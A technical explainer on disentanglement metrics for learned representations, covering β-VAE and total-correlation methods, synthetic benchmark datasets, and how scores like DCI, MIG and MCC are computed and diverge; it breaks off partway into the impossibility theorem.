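# Disentanglement metrics for learned representations: how they work, why they depend on synthetic data, and whether they track what people can interpret

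## What a disentangled representation is and how it is learned

A representation is a short list of numbers that a model computes from an input, such as an image, for use in place of the input. Researchers call a representation disentangled when each number varies with one property of the data and not with the others. A disentanglement metric scores how closely the individual numbers match known properties of the data. Most of the standard metrics date from 2017 and 2018, when several groups were training neural networks to find disentangled representations in unlabelled images and wanted to compare the results.

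### One image, five factors

One 64-by-64-pixel image from *dSprites* (2017), by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, shows a white heart on a black background. A program drew it from five settings: shape, rotation, size, x-position and y-position. Each setting is called a factor of variation, or factor, and the recorded settings are the image's ground truth. A model in training receives only the pixels.

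The model computes a code, another word for the representation, from those pixels. Each number in the code is a code dimension (many papers write "latent" or "latent unit"). A code is disentangled if, for example, its first dimension rises as the heart moves right, its second rises as the heart moves up, and further dimensions represent size, rotation and shape. If the first two dimensions were instead x + y and x − y, the code would carry the same information, since half the sum of the two numbers gives x and half their difference gives y. But the code would be entangled, because moving the heart right would change both numbers, and a high value of the first could mean that the heart is far to the right, near the top, or a bit of both.

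Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, define a disentangled representation as one in which single units respond to changes in single factors and are relatively invariant to changes in the others. They took this definition from earlier work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, and most later papers use some version of it. It is more an intuition than a formal definition, and Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, note that no formal version has been widely accepted.

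### From the autoencoder to the β-VAE

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a code, the decoder turns the code back into an image, and training reduces the difference between the two images. If the code has only ten or so numbers, the encoder has to keep the information that helps the decoder most. But this objective doesn't favour one factor per dimension, because a decoder can work from x + y and x − y just as well as from the factors x and y.

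A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise and a penalty to an ordinary autoencoder. For each code dimension, the encoder outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve instead of a single value, and the decoder receives a random draw from that curve. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are the same. It compares the encoder's bell curves with a fixed target, the prior, which normally has mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension and no dependence between dimensions. Researchers call such a prior factorised because the probability of a whole code is the product of the probabilities of its dimensions.

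The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues multiplies this penalty by a number β. For an image x and a code z, training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term measures reconstruction by how probable the decoder makes the original image, averaged over random draws of the code. In the second term, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for that image and p(z) is the prior. With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues used β = 4 on dSprites and β = 250 on photographs of celebrities. A large β makes the reconstruction blurrier. Past some point it also makes the code worse, because the penalty leaves too little capacity for all the factors and they become entangled again.

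*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) proposes an explanation for why a heavier penalty separates factors. The penalty caps how much information about each image the code can carry. When the cap is tight, the model gains most by encoding position, because a copy of the heart that is a few pixels off matches the original very badly. As the cap loosens, other factors become worth encoding too. A simplified model with an adjustable cap encoded only position at 3.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), then added size at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. The factors therefore need different amounts of capacity. Since the encoder can adjust its noise only along individual dimensions, it is efficient to give each factor its own dimension.

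The last step is a hypothesis. The simplified model received the true factors already separated, so the experiment shows the order in which factors become worth encoding, not that an encoder will separate them. Burgess and colleagues came closer to testing this in a second experiment, where they trained an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE on images of a blurry blob that varied only in x- and y-position. The VAE spread the two factors over four code dimensions, while the β-VAE, with β at 150, used two.

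### Total correlation and the later VAEs

The KL penalty does several jobs at once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split its average over the dataset into three parts:

average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and code, that is, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The sum at the end keeps each code dimension close to its own prior. TC(z) is the total correlation:

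TC(z) = KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) · q(z₂) · … · q(zₖ) )

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and the product on the right is what that distribution would be if its k dimensions varied independently. Total correlation measures how dependent the dimensions are, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. Raising β causes the blur because it penalises all three parts, including the information about the image that the decoder needs.

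Three later methods aim at the dependence itself:

- FactorVAE, from Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, keeps the ordinary VAE objective and adds a penalty on total correlation, using a second network to estimate it.
- β-TCVAE, from Chen and colleagues, applies β to the total correlation term alone and estimates that term from each training batch, with no extra network.
- DIP-VAE, from Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, pushes the covariance matrix of the codes towards the identity matrix, so that the dimensions become uncorrelated. Version I does this for the encoder's means and version II for the sampled codes.

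The dimensions of a code can be independent without being disentangled. Kim and Mnih point out that a code carrying no information about the image has a total correlation of zero. Higgins and colleagues note that principal component analysis projects data onto independent directions, but these generally do not line up with the factors. None of the VAE methods is guaranteed to find the true factors. Work on the total correlation penalty continues. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) breaks total correlation into smaller pieces, and *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) uses FactorVAE and β-TCVAE as its examples of full disentanglement.

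### Latent traversals

Researchers first judged these models by eye. They encoded a seed image, then changed one code dimension in steps, typically from −3 to 3, while holding the others at their encoded values. They decoded the result at each step to get a row of images called a latent traversal. If the heart only slides sideways along the row, the dimension encodes x-position, but if it also grows, the dimension mixes two factors.

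In Higgins and colleagues' traversals on dSprites, the β-VAE had one dimension for x-position, one for y-position, one for size and two for rotation, which resembled the sine and cosine of the angle. They described the result as good but not perfect, and they listed no dimension for shape. In the ordinary VAE, every dimension but one encoded at least two factors. The two models differed in a similar way on celebrity photographs, where the VAE dimension that turned the head also changed the person's expression, gender and whether they wore glasses.

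As late as 2018, *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* called visual inspection the standard form of evaluation. Kim and Mnih thought it was a poor way to compare algorithms, because a fair comparison would need many traversals, over several seed images, training runs and stages of training, and the judgment would still be subjective. They considered traversals useful for showing that a model had failed, and conceded that there was no other option for data without recorded factors.

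### Why researchers expected interpretable codes

Higgins and colleagues give the example of a simulator that picks shape, colour and size independently, so it can produce a small green apple, a small red one or a big green one. If a code keeps the three factors in separate dimensions, a very simple classifier can recognise an apple by its shape, whatever its colour or size. They consider a code interpretable when such a simple classifier is enough. Kumar and colleagues refer more directly to people, writing that a human expert "may be able to assign meanings to the dimensions". They add that someone could then intervene on a few dimensions and observe the effects.

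The argument assumes that people find the factors meaningful. Higgins and colleagues state this assumption and add that alignment with factors that are intuitive for humans is "not guaranteed", though they found it to be very common. The assumption is easy to accept for a factor like the size of a heart. It is less clear that a person can understand a whole code once each of its dimensions has a sensible name, and neither paper reports testing this with users.

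### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

The phrase "one factor per dimension" combines three requirements. Eastwood and Williams distinguished them, and Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) did so independently in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*. A code is modular if each code dimension depends on at most one factor, compact if each factor sits in one code dimension, and explicit if the factor values can be recovered from the code. Ridgeway and Mozer also want the recovery to be simple, for example linear.

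These names come from Ridgeway and Mozer. Eastwood and Williams call the properties disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, so a "disentanglement" score in their sense measures only modularity. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024) still compare metrics by which of the three properties each one measures.

Any of the three properties can hold without the other two. The heart's position is enough to illustrate this, with x and y each a whole number from 1 to 32.

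- **Explicit only.** The code is the pair x + y and x − y. Simple arithmetic recovers both factors, but each dimension depends on both and each factor is spread over two dimensions.
- **Compact only.** The code is the single number x + y. Each factor affects just one dimension. That dimension mixes them, and a value of 30 could mean x = 10 and y = 20 or the reverse.
- **Modular only.** The first number records whether the heart is in the left or right half of the image, and the second whether its column is odd or even. Both depend on x alone. But x takes up two dimensions, its exact value is lost, and y is missing altogether.

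A code can be modular without covering every factor, so Ridgeway and Mozer report explicitness alongside modularity.

They leave compactness out of their definition of disentanglement, and their main example is rotation. If a single number encodes the angle, it jumps from 360° back to 0° even though the two images are identical. Encoding the angle as its sine and cosine removes the jump but takes two dimensions. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, add that a factor such as facial expression is unlikely to fit in one dimension. Eastwood and Williams keep compactness as a criterion, but also accept that a single dimension with a standard bell-curve prior cannot accurately capture a circular factor. The β-VAE trained on dSprites used two dimensions for rotation, which lowers its compactness score even though this is arguably the right way to encode an angle.

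### The standard datasets

Scoring a code against the factors that generated the data requires knowing their true values, so the field relies on a few datasets whose creators set those values themselves. Three of the five usual datasets consist of computer-rendered images.

dSprites contains 737,280 images, one for every combination of 3 shapes (square, ellipse and heart), 40 rotations, 6 sizes, 32 x-positions and 32 y-positions. Matthey and colleagues added no noise and describe the dataset as a unit test. Their files list a sixth factor, colour, which is always white. Locatello and colleagues later made three harder versions: one with randomly coloured shapes, one with a noisy background, and one with patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* behind the shape.

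Shapes3D, which Chris Burgess and Hyunjik Kim released in 2018, shows a single object in a simple three-dimensional scene. Kim and Mnih report that it has 480,000 images and that its factors are shape (4 values), size (8), orientation (15), and the colours of the floor, wall and object (10 each). Cars3D, which Locatello and colleagues credit to Reed and colleagues (2015), contains renderings of three-dimensional car models. Its factors are the car model and two viewing angles, elevation and azimuth (the angle around the car).

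SmallNORB and part of MPI3D consist of photographs of real objects under controlled conditions. LeCun and colleagues made SmallNORB in 2004 by photographing toys. Its factors are elevation, azimuth, lighting and the toy's category. Gondal and colleagues introduced MPI3D in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019). It shows a robotic arm manipulating an object, in three versions: camera images of the real arm, a realistic simulation and a cruder "toy" simulation. *Function Contrastive Learning of Transferable Meta-Representations* (2020) lists seven factors: object colour (6 values), object shape (6), object size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3) and the arm's rotation about two axes (40 each). Each version has 1,036,800 images, which equals the number of possible combinations of these values.

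A full grid of this kind makes the factors statistically independent, so knowing an object's colour does not help predict its shape. Factors are rarely independent in ordinary collections of photographs. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit, whose type and colour are different concepts even though the colour depends on the type.

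## How the standard metrics are computed

An evaluator needs a trained model, a set of images and some knowledge of the factors behind those images to compute a disentanglement metric. The result is usually a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the code dimensions correspond to the factors. Carbonneau and colleagues sort the metrics into three families. For an intervention-based metric, the evaluator holds a factor fixed and checks which code dimensions stay fixed with it. For a predictor-based metric, the evaluator trains a second model to recover the factors from the codes and checks which dimensions its predictions depend on. Information-based metrics start from the mutual information between each factor and each code dimension.

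Metrics in the same family can differ in whether they measure modularity, compactness or explicitness. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) sorts five of the older metrics into two groups, one reflecting modularity and the other compactness, and each group contains a predictor-based metric.

In the formulas below, K is the number of factors, d is the number of code dimensions, vⱼ is factor j and zᵢ is code dimension i. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores share their names with models but apply to any model, so Carbonneau and colleagues rename them Z-diff and Z-min Variance to avoid confusion.

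### Intervention-based metrics

Higgins and colleagues introduced the BetaVAE score along with the β-VAE. The recipe is:

1. Pick one of the K factors at random, for example size.
2. Draw L pairs of images. The two images in a pair have the same size and random values of every other factor.
3. Encode both images, using the encoder's means as the codes, and take the absolute difference in each code dimension.
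4. Average the differences over the L pairs. This gives one vector of d numbers, with the label "size".
5. Repeat many times, train a linear classifier to predict the label from the vector, and report its accuracy.

Suppose there are three factors, including size, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the code copies them. When the two items in each pair have the same size, the average difference is 0 in the size dimension and about 1/3 in the other two, because two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average. The classifier only has to find the dimension where this average is 0 to identify the shared factor.

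Higgins and colleagues chose a linear classifier so that it could not do any nonlinear disentangling itself. They took differences between codes to make the classifier's inputs less noisy and less dependent on the particular images. A classifier that guesses at random among K factors is right 1/K of the time, so the lowest score to expect on data with five factors is 0.2. Carbonneau and colleagues therefore suggest rescaling the score.

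Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score as a replacement, mainly because a code that has captured all but one of the factors can still get a perfect BetaVAE score. Their version has no classifier to train:

1. Measure the standard deviation of each code dimension over the whole dataset, and discard the dimensions that carry no information about the image.
2. Pick a factor and a value for it, and draw L images that share this value and vary at random in everything else.
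3. Divide each code dimension by its standard deviation and compute its variance within the batch.
4. Record a vote, which consists of the dimension with the lowest variance and the factor that the batch had in common.
5. Repeat, and count the votes.

Let Vⱼₖ be the number of votes in which dimension j had the lowest variance with factor k fixed. The classifier is a majority rule:

C(j) = the factor k with the largest Vⱼₖ

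The score is the share of votes that this rule predicts correctly. Suppose dimension 3 has the lowest variance in 100 votes, 90 with size fixed and 10 with rotation fixed. The rule predicts "size" for all 100 and is right for 90. Dividing by the standard deviation prevents a dimension with a small range from having the lowest variance in every batch.

Kim and Mnih computed their score from 800 votes, each based on a batch of 100 images, in a few seconds on one graphics processor. The BetaVAE score took them about 30 minutes. Both scores are meant to measure modularity, but later tests on hand-built codes cast doubt on how well they do. Neither is meant to detect a lack of compactness. If two dimensions both encode size, each can have the lowest variance in some batches where size is fixed, and the majority rule will assign both to size.

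*Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (2018) introduced the interventional robustness score (IRS), which reverses the procedure. The evaluator takes the code dimension for some target factor, changes the other factors, and measures how far the dimension moves. Let m(a) be the dimension's average value over images in which the target factor equals a. Let m(a, b) be its average over the images in which the other factors also have a particular setting b. Then

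IRS = 1 − [ average over a of the maximum over b of |m(a) − m(a, b)| ] / [ largest shift with nothing held fixed ]

Dividing by the denominator expresses the shift as a fraction of the dimension's whole range. Suppose a dimension encodes the heart's x-position but also varies slightly with its size. At each x-position, changing the size moves the dimension's average by at most 0.1. When x-position can vary too, the average can move by 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. For each value of the target, the metric uses the largest shift that any setting of the other factors produces, however rare that setting is.

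Locatello and colleagues distinguish these scores using two terms from Shu and colleagues (2020). An encoder is consistent if fixing a factor fixes the corresponding code dimensions, and restrictive if changing one factor alone changes only the corresponding dimensions. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores test consistency, and IRS tests restrictiveness. In theory, the two conditions are equivalent when the factors are independent and have no hidden common cause.

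A less common relative, which Carbonneau and colleagues call Z-max Variance, fixes every factor except one and records the dimension with the highest variance.

### Predictor-based metrics

Eastwood and Williams train one predictor for each factor, with the whole code as its input. From each predictor they extract a number Rᵢⱼ, which measures how important code dimension i is for predicting factor j. They use two kinds of predictor, the lasso and the random forest. The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, and the size of a dimension's weight gives its importance. A random forest averages many decision trees, and importance reflects how much the trees gain by splitting on that dimension.

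The result is a table with one row for each code dimension and one column for each factor. DCI disentanglement, their score for modularity, works along the rows. The evaluator divides each row by its total to get shares Pᵢⱼ and computes

Dᵢ = 1 + ( Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ ) / log K

Dᵢ is one minus the entropy of the row, with entropy scaled so that its maximum is 1. It is 1 if the dimension helps to predict just one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score is the average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance in the table, so a dimension that predicts nothing has no effect on the score.

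DCI completeness, the score for compactness, applies the same formula to the columns. With Qᵢⱼ as dimension i's share of the total for factor j,

Cⱼ = 1 + ( Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log Qᵢⱼ ) / log d

The overall score is the unweighted average of the Cⱼ. The third score, informativeness, is calculated from the prediction error. *DCI-ES* (2022), an extension of the framework, defines it as one minus the predictor's expected loss, averaged over the factors. Carbonneau and colleagues use 1 − 6 × (mean squared error) for factors scaled between 0 and 1, because two unrelated random numbers in that range have an expected squared difference of 1/6.

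Informativeness depends on the predictor as well as the code. If the predictor is too simple, it will leave information in the code unused, and the score will be low. *DCI-ES* adds a separate measure of explicitness to deal with this.

Kumar and colleagues' SAP score (for "separated attribute predictability") also starts from a table, but its predictors get only one code dimension at a time. For a continuous factor, the entry Sᵢⱼ is the R² of a linear regression of factor j on dimension i, meaning the share of the factor's variance that the regression explains. For a categorical factor it is the accuracy of a classifier. The score is the gap between the best and second-best entries for each factor, averaged over the factors:

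SAP = (1/K) Σⱼ ( best Sᵢⱼ − second-best Sᵢⱼ )

SAP depends on both compactness and explicitness but doesn't separate them. A small gap can mean that two dimensions both predict the factor well, which is a lack of compactness, or that no dimension predicts it well, which often reflects a lack of explicitness.

Ridgeway and Mozer measure explicitness on its own. For each value of each factor, they train a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, on the whole code. They average the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, across these classifiers. Random guessing scores 0.5, so this score also needs rescaling to be comparable with the others.

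### Information-based metrics

Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG) as a score that needs no classifier and makes no assumption about the shape of the relationship between code and factor. The mutual information between a code dimension and a factor is

I(zᵢ; vⱼ) = H(vⱼ) − H(vⱼ | zᵢ)

where H(vⱼ) is the factor's entropy, or the uncertainty about it in bits, and H(vⱼ | zᵢ) is the uncertainty that remains once zᵢ is known. The mutual information is 0 if the two are independent and equals H(vⱼ) if zᵢ determines the factor completely. In practice the evaluator usually sorts the values of the code dimension into bins, does the same for the factor if necessary, and counts how often each pair of bins occurs together:

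I(zᵢ; vⱼ) = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) P(b) ) ]

Here P(a, b) is the share of images with the code dimension in bin a and the factor in bin b, and the sum runs over all pairs of bins. For each factor, MIG is the gap between the two most informative dimensions, divided by the factor's entropy:

MIG = (1/K) Σⱼ [ best I(zᵢ; vⱼ) − second-best I(zᵢ; vⱼ) ] / H(vⱼ)

MIG measures compactness. It can still be high if one dimension encodes two factors, as long as no other dimension encodes either of them.

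Ridgeway and Mozer's Modularity score (with a capital here, to distinguish it from the property) uses the same table of mutual information but reads it by row. For each code dimension, let v* be the factor it is most informative about. Then

Mᵢ = 1 − [ sum of I(zᵢ; vⱼ)² over the other factors ] / [ (K − 1) · I(zᵢ; v*)² ]

and the score is the plain average of the Mᵢ over the code dimensions.

Later metrics extend MIG to detect a lack of modularity as well. MIG-sup computes the gap in mutual information between each code dimension's top two factors and is meant to be used alongside MIG. DCIMIG also computes a gap for each code dimension, but it keeps only the largest gap belonging to each factor and divides the sum of these by the total entropy of the factors.

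Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, proposed JEMMIG, which combines the gap with the joint entropy of the factor and its best dimension:

JEMMIG = H(z*, vⱼ) − I(z*, vⱼ) + I(z°, vⱼ)

where z* is the best dimension for the factor and z° the second best. Information in z* that has nothing to do with the factor raises the joint entropy. Lower values are better, which is the reverse of the other scores.

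### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has two factors, size and position, each with four equally likely values and therefore 2 bits of entropy. A model has three code dimensions, with the following mutual information in bits:

| Code dimension | Size | Position |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| z₂ | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| z₃ | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The first dimension encodes size, and the other two each encode part of the object's position. For example, z₂ might roughly record whether the object is in the left or right half of the image, and z₃ which of two places it occupies within that half.

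**MIG.** For size, the two highest entries are 1.6 and 0.2, so the gap is 1.4/2 = 0.70. For position, they are 1.0 and 0.9, so the gap is 0.1/2 = 0.05. MIG is the average of the two gaps, (0.70 + 0.05)/2 = 0.375.

**Modularity.** With two factors, K − 1 is 1.

- z₁: 1 − 0.1²/1.6² = 0.996
- z₂: 1 − 0.2²/1.0² = 0.960
- z₃: 1 − 0²/0.9² = 1

The average is about 0.985.

A real **DCI disentanglement** score would use importances from a trained predictor, but the formulas work on any table of non-negative numbers. Locatello and colleagues also apply them to mutual information, to separate the effect of the method for estimating the table from the effect of the method for summarising it. With two factors, the logarithms have base 2.

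- z₁ has shares 1.6/1.7 = 0.941 and 0.1/1.7 = 0.059. Their entropy is 0.323, so D₁ = 0.677.
- z₂ has shares 0.2/1.2 = 0.167 and 1.0/1.2 = 0.833. Their entropy is 0.650, so D₂ = 0.350.
- z₃ has shares 0 and 1, so D₃ = 1.

The row totals are 1.7, 1.2 and 0.9, which add up to 3.8. The weighted average is (1.7 × 0.677 + 1.2 × 0.350 + 0.9 × 1)/3.8, or about 0.65.

**DCI completeness.** With three code dimensions, the logarithms have base 3.

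- Size has shares 1.6/1.8 = 0.889, 0.2/1.8 = 0.111 and 0. Their entropy is 0.318, so C = 0.682.
- Position has shares 0.1/2 = 0.05, 1.0/2 = 0.50 and 0.9/2 = 0.45. Their entropy is 0.779, so C = 0.221.

The average is about 0.45.

The same code therefore scores 0.375, 0.985, 0.65 or 0.45, depending on the metric. Most of the spread comes from whether the metric compares entries within a column or within a row. MIG and completeness compare entries within a column, and the position column has two nearly equal entries, so both scores are low. Modularity and DCI disentanglement compare entries within a row, and every row has one dominant entry, so their scores are higher.

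The Modularity score and DCI disentanglement both target modularity, but the first is 0.985 and the second is 0.65. The difference comes mainly from z₂, which is five times as informative about position as about size. The Modularity score squares the ratio of the smaller value to the larger, so the information about size lowers z₂'s score by only 1/25, or 0.04. DCI disentanglement instead uses the entropy of the two shares. Size has a share of one sixth, and a split of one sixth to five sixths already has 65% of the maximum entropy. Because entropy rises steeply for small shares, DCI disentanglement penalizes slight mixing much more.

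MIG can rise when a code loses information. Deleting z₃ would remove 0.9 bits of information about position, but it would increase the gap for position to (1.0 − 0.1)/2 = 0.45 and raise MIG from 0.375 to 0.575. For the original three dimensions, the variants that take gaps by row give higher scores than MIG, with MIG-sup at 0.53 and DCIMIG at 0.60.

### MCC and linear R²

Work on identifiability uses a partly different set of scores. Researchers in this field, which includes nonlinear independent component analysis and causal representation learning, look for conditions that guarantee a model recovers the true factors, up to a stated class of harmless changes, and then test the guarantee in experiments. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues reviewed this literature in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) and found that its most common metrics are MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement.

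MCC is the mean correlation coefficient. The evaluator computes the correlation between every code dimension and every factor, ignoring signs. An algorithm then pairs each factor with a different code dimension so that the total correlation is as large as possible, and MCC is the average over the pairs:

MCC = (1/K) · maximum over one-to-one pairings of Σⱼ |corr(z paired with vⱼ, vⱼ)|

With Pearson correlation, MCC equals 1 when the model recovers each factor up to reordering and rescaling. With Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, MCC can also equal 1 when the relationship between each factor and its recovered version is curved, as long as it always rises or always falls.

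For linear R², the evaluator fits a linear regression from the whole code to each factor and reports the share of variance explained. The score equals 1 when the model has recovered the factors up to any invertible linear mixture, so it measures the simplest kind of explicitness and does not detect such mixing.

The metrics give different scores to an entangled code that represents the heart's position as x + y and x − y. A linear regression recovers both coordinates exactly, so linear R² is 1. If x and y are independent and have the same spread, each code dimension has an absolute correlation of 1/√2 with each factor, so MCC is about 0.71. Since both dimensions are equally related to both factors, MIG, Modularity and DCI disentanglement (with a linear predictor) are all 0. A thoroughly mixed code can therefore have an MCC of 0.71, so this score does not mean that a code is 71% of the way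 to disentanglement.

A perfect MCC requires each factor to have its own dimension that tracks it exactly, at least when there are as many dimensions as factors. Of the three properties, this implies explicitness and, if the factors are independent, modularity for the paired dimensions. It does not imply compactness, because the calculation ignores extra copies of a factor in unpaired dimensions.

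### Choices that change the score

Two papers can report the same metric but compute it differently. Locatello and colleagues wrote their own versions of seven metrics, several of which differ from the originals, and released them in disentanglement_lib, a library that later work has used widely. For DCI, they replaced the lasso or random forest with gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. For SAP, they used a linear support vector machine, a type of classifier, whereas Kumar and colleagues had proposed linear regression for continuous factors. For MIG, they used the encoder's means instead of random draws from its output distribution, which Chen and colleagues had used.

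Information-based scores depend on how many bins the evaluator divides each code dimension into. With a single bin, no dimension carries any information and every gap is 0. If each bin holds a single image, the bin identifies the image and therefore its factor values. Every dimension, including pure noise, then appears to determine every factor, and the gaps are again 0.

Locatello and colleagues use 20 bins and 10,000 images, and they compute the factor's entropy with the same 20 bins. If they left the factor unbinned, even a perfect dimension could score only about 0.86 on MIG for x-position in dSprites, because the 32 positions have an entropy of 5 bits and 20 bins can carry at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits.

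The intervention-based scores have a similar problem with continuous factors, whose values have to be grouped into bins. Wide bins group images that still differ in the factor that is supposed to be fixed, and narrow bins contain too few images. Carbonneau and colleagues knew of no established procedure for choosing the width.

DCI completeness depends on the type of predictor used to compute it. Suppose a code stores each of four factors twice, in eight dimensions. A random forest tends to use both copies, and if it uses them equally, completeness is 1 − log 2/log 8, or 0.67. The lasso uses only one copy, so the same code gets a perfect score of 1. When Carbonneau and colleagues ran this case, they got 0.7 with the random forest and 1.0 with the lasso.

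The predictor's settings also affect the scores. A random forest that overfits makes explicitness look too high and the other two properties too low, so Carbonneau and colleagues recommend tuning it by cross-validation. This tuning made DCI with a random forest by far the slowest metric they ran. Kim and Mnih found that the BetaVAE score kept rising the longer they trained its classifier, so a low score can result from stopping the training early.

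An evaluator can score either the means that a VAE's encoder outputs or samples from the encoder's distributions. Samples contain noise, which lowers their mutual information with the factors. Suppose the means of a dimension have a variance of 0.75 across the dataset and the encoder adds noise with a variance of 0.25. The samples can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + 0.75/0.25) = 1 bit, while the means could still carry the full 2 bits of a factor with four equally likely values.

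If the evaluator fits the bins to each dimension's range, using the means can also hide differences in scale between dimensions. A dimension that the decoder barely uses, with means that vary by a hundredth of a unit, then counts as much as one whose means vary by three units. FactorVAE's rule of discarding inactive dimensions guards against this, and Locatello and colleagues set the cut-off at a variance of 0.05. The standard formula for MIG has no such rule.

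**Normalisation.** MIG divides each gap by the factor's entropy, so the same gap scores higher for a factor with less entropy. A gap of 0.4 bits gives a score of 0.8 for a factor with 0.5 bits of entropy, such as a rare yes-or-no attribute, but only 0.2 for a factor with 2 bits. Do and Tran advise caution about the division for this reason. In dSprites, all values of a factor are equally common, so factors differ in entropy only because they have different numbers of values. The effect matters more for labels on photographs, where some attributes are rare.

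### What each metric must be given

Some metrics require a factor value for each image, while others require the evaluator to fix one factor and draw new values for the rest.

| Metric | Property it targets | What the evaluator must supply |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE score | Modularity | Pairs of images that share the value of one known factor, with all other factors drawn afresh |
| FactorVAE score | Modularity | Batches that share the value of one known factor, with all other factors drawn afresh, plus a sample of the whole dataset |
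| IRS | Modularity | The power to set the target factor and the others, or values of all of them for enough images to cover the combinations |
| DCI | Modularity, compactness and explicitness, as separate scores | The value of every factor for every image |
| SAP | Compactness, mixed with explicitness | The value of every factor for every image |
| Explicitness score | Explicitness | The value of every factor for every image, in discrete classes |
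| MIG | Compactness | The value of every factor for every image; the original estimator also assumes a known process that generates images from factors |
| Modularity score | Modularity | The value of every factor for every image |
| MCC | A one-to-one match between factors and dimensions | The numerical value of every factor for every image |
| Linear R² | Explicitness, for linear recovery only | The numerical value of every factor for every image |

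To compute the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, the evaluator doesn't need to know how large a heart is, only that all the hearts in a batch are the same size. But everything else about the images has to vary independently, and the scores use many images. With Locatello and colleagues' settings of 64 pairs per vector, 10,000 vectors for training and 5,000 for testing, the BetaVAE score requires 1.92 million image draws, about 2.6 times the number of images in dSprites.

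A simulator can supply these images. A complete grid such as dSprites also works, because the evaluator can look up the images instead of rendering them. Fixing size at one of its six values leaves 122,880 images, which cover every combination of the other factors equally, so selecting the images in which a factor has some value is equivalent to setting the factor to that value. IRS relies on this equivalence. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* gives a way to estimate IRS from recorded data alone, in time proportional to the size of the dataset.

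The substitution fails with ordinary photographs. Do and Tran give the example that men usually have beards and short hair. An evaluator who wanted a FactorVAE score for beards could collect a batch of bearded faces, but nearly all of them would be men, and many would have short hair. The code dimensions for sex and hair length would vary little, as would the dimension for beards, and any of the three might have the lowest variance. To fix this, the evaluator would need bearded women in the same proportion as bearded men.

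Scores that fix several factors at once need even more data. Carbonneau and colleagues calculate that with eight factors in ten bins each, fixing seven of them for Z-max Variance gives 10 million combinations, far more than their 100,000 samples could cover.

The metrics based on a table seem easier to use on real data, since they need labels but no interventions, and people can label a few thousand photographs. Locatello and colleagues computed theirs from 10,000 labelled images, plus 5,000 test images for the metrics that use a predictor. They found the results fairly stable from one run to the next, but noticeably less stable with only 100 labelled images.

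The list of factors must also be complete, which is a harder requirement to meet. Do and Tran point out that a code dimension can satisfy all three of Eastwood and Williams's criteria for a factor and still contain unlabelled information about the image. For example, a dimension that follows both hair colour and the background would look perfectly modular if nobody had labelled the background. The evaluator can be sure that the labels cover everything that varies only if the dataset is synthetic.

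The original MIG estimator goes further and assumes that the dataset contains every image a given factor value can produce. Do and Tran consider this valid only for toy datasets in which the evaluator knows exactly how the factors generate the images. Their alternative, Robust MIG, draws images from the dataset and needs only the probability of each factor value given the image, which could come from a separate expert model. This removes the assumption about how the images were generated, but someone still has to choose and label the factors.

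The need for ground truth is awkward for methods meant to find factors in unlabelled data. Kim and Mnih acknowledged this in 2018. They thought the field needed a metric that works without ground truth, and that supervised metrics would still be useful as a gold standard for checking it.

Do and Tran proposed several label-free metrics. One, WSEPIN, measures how much information about the image each code dimension adds to what the other dimensions already contain, then averages these amounts, giving more weight to the more informative dimensions. It can show that the dimensions are informative and do not duplicate one another, but not whether any of them corresponds to something a person would recognise. Do and Tran return to human-defined labels when they measure interpretability.

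## What theory says about scoring against known factors

Every standard metric compares a code with a list of recorded factors. This raises two theoretical problems: whether a learner could recover those factors from unlabelled data, and whether a person would describe the data using the factors that generated it.

### The impossibility theorem

The main negative result comes from Locatello and colleagues, who first published it in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). It covers any set of two or more factors v that vary continuously and independently. For any such set there are infinitely many invertible functions f with two properties:

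- The new factors f(v) have exactly the same distribution as the old factors v.
- Every new factor depends on every old one. In symbols, ∂fᵢ/∂vⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere.

The case of two bell curves is easy to work out. Suppose a program draws a heart from two independent numbers, its size a and its horizontal position b, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

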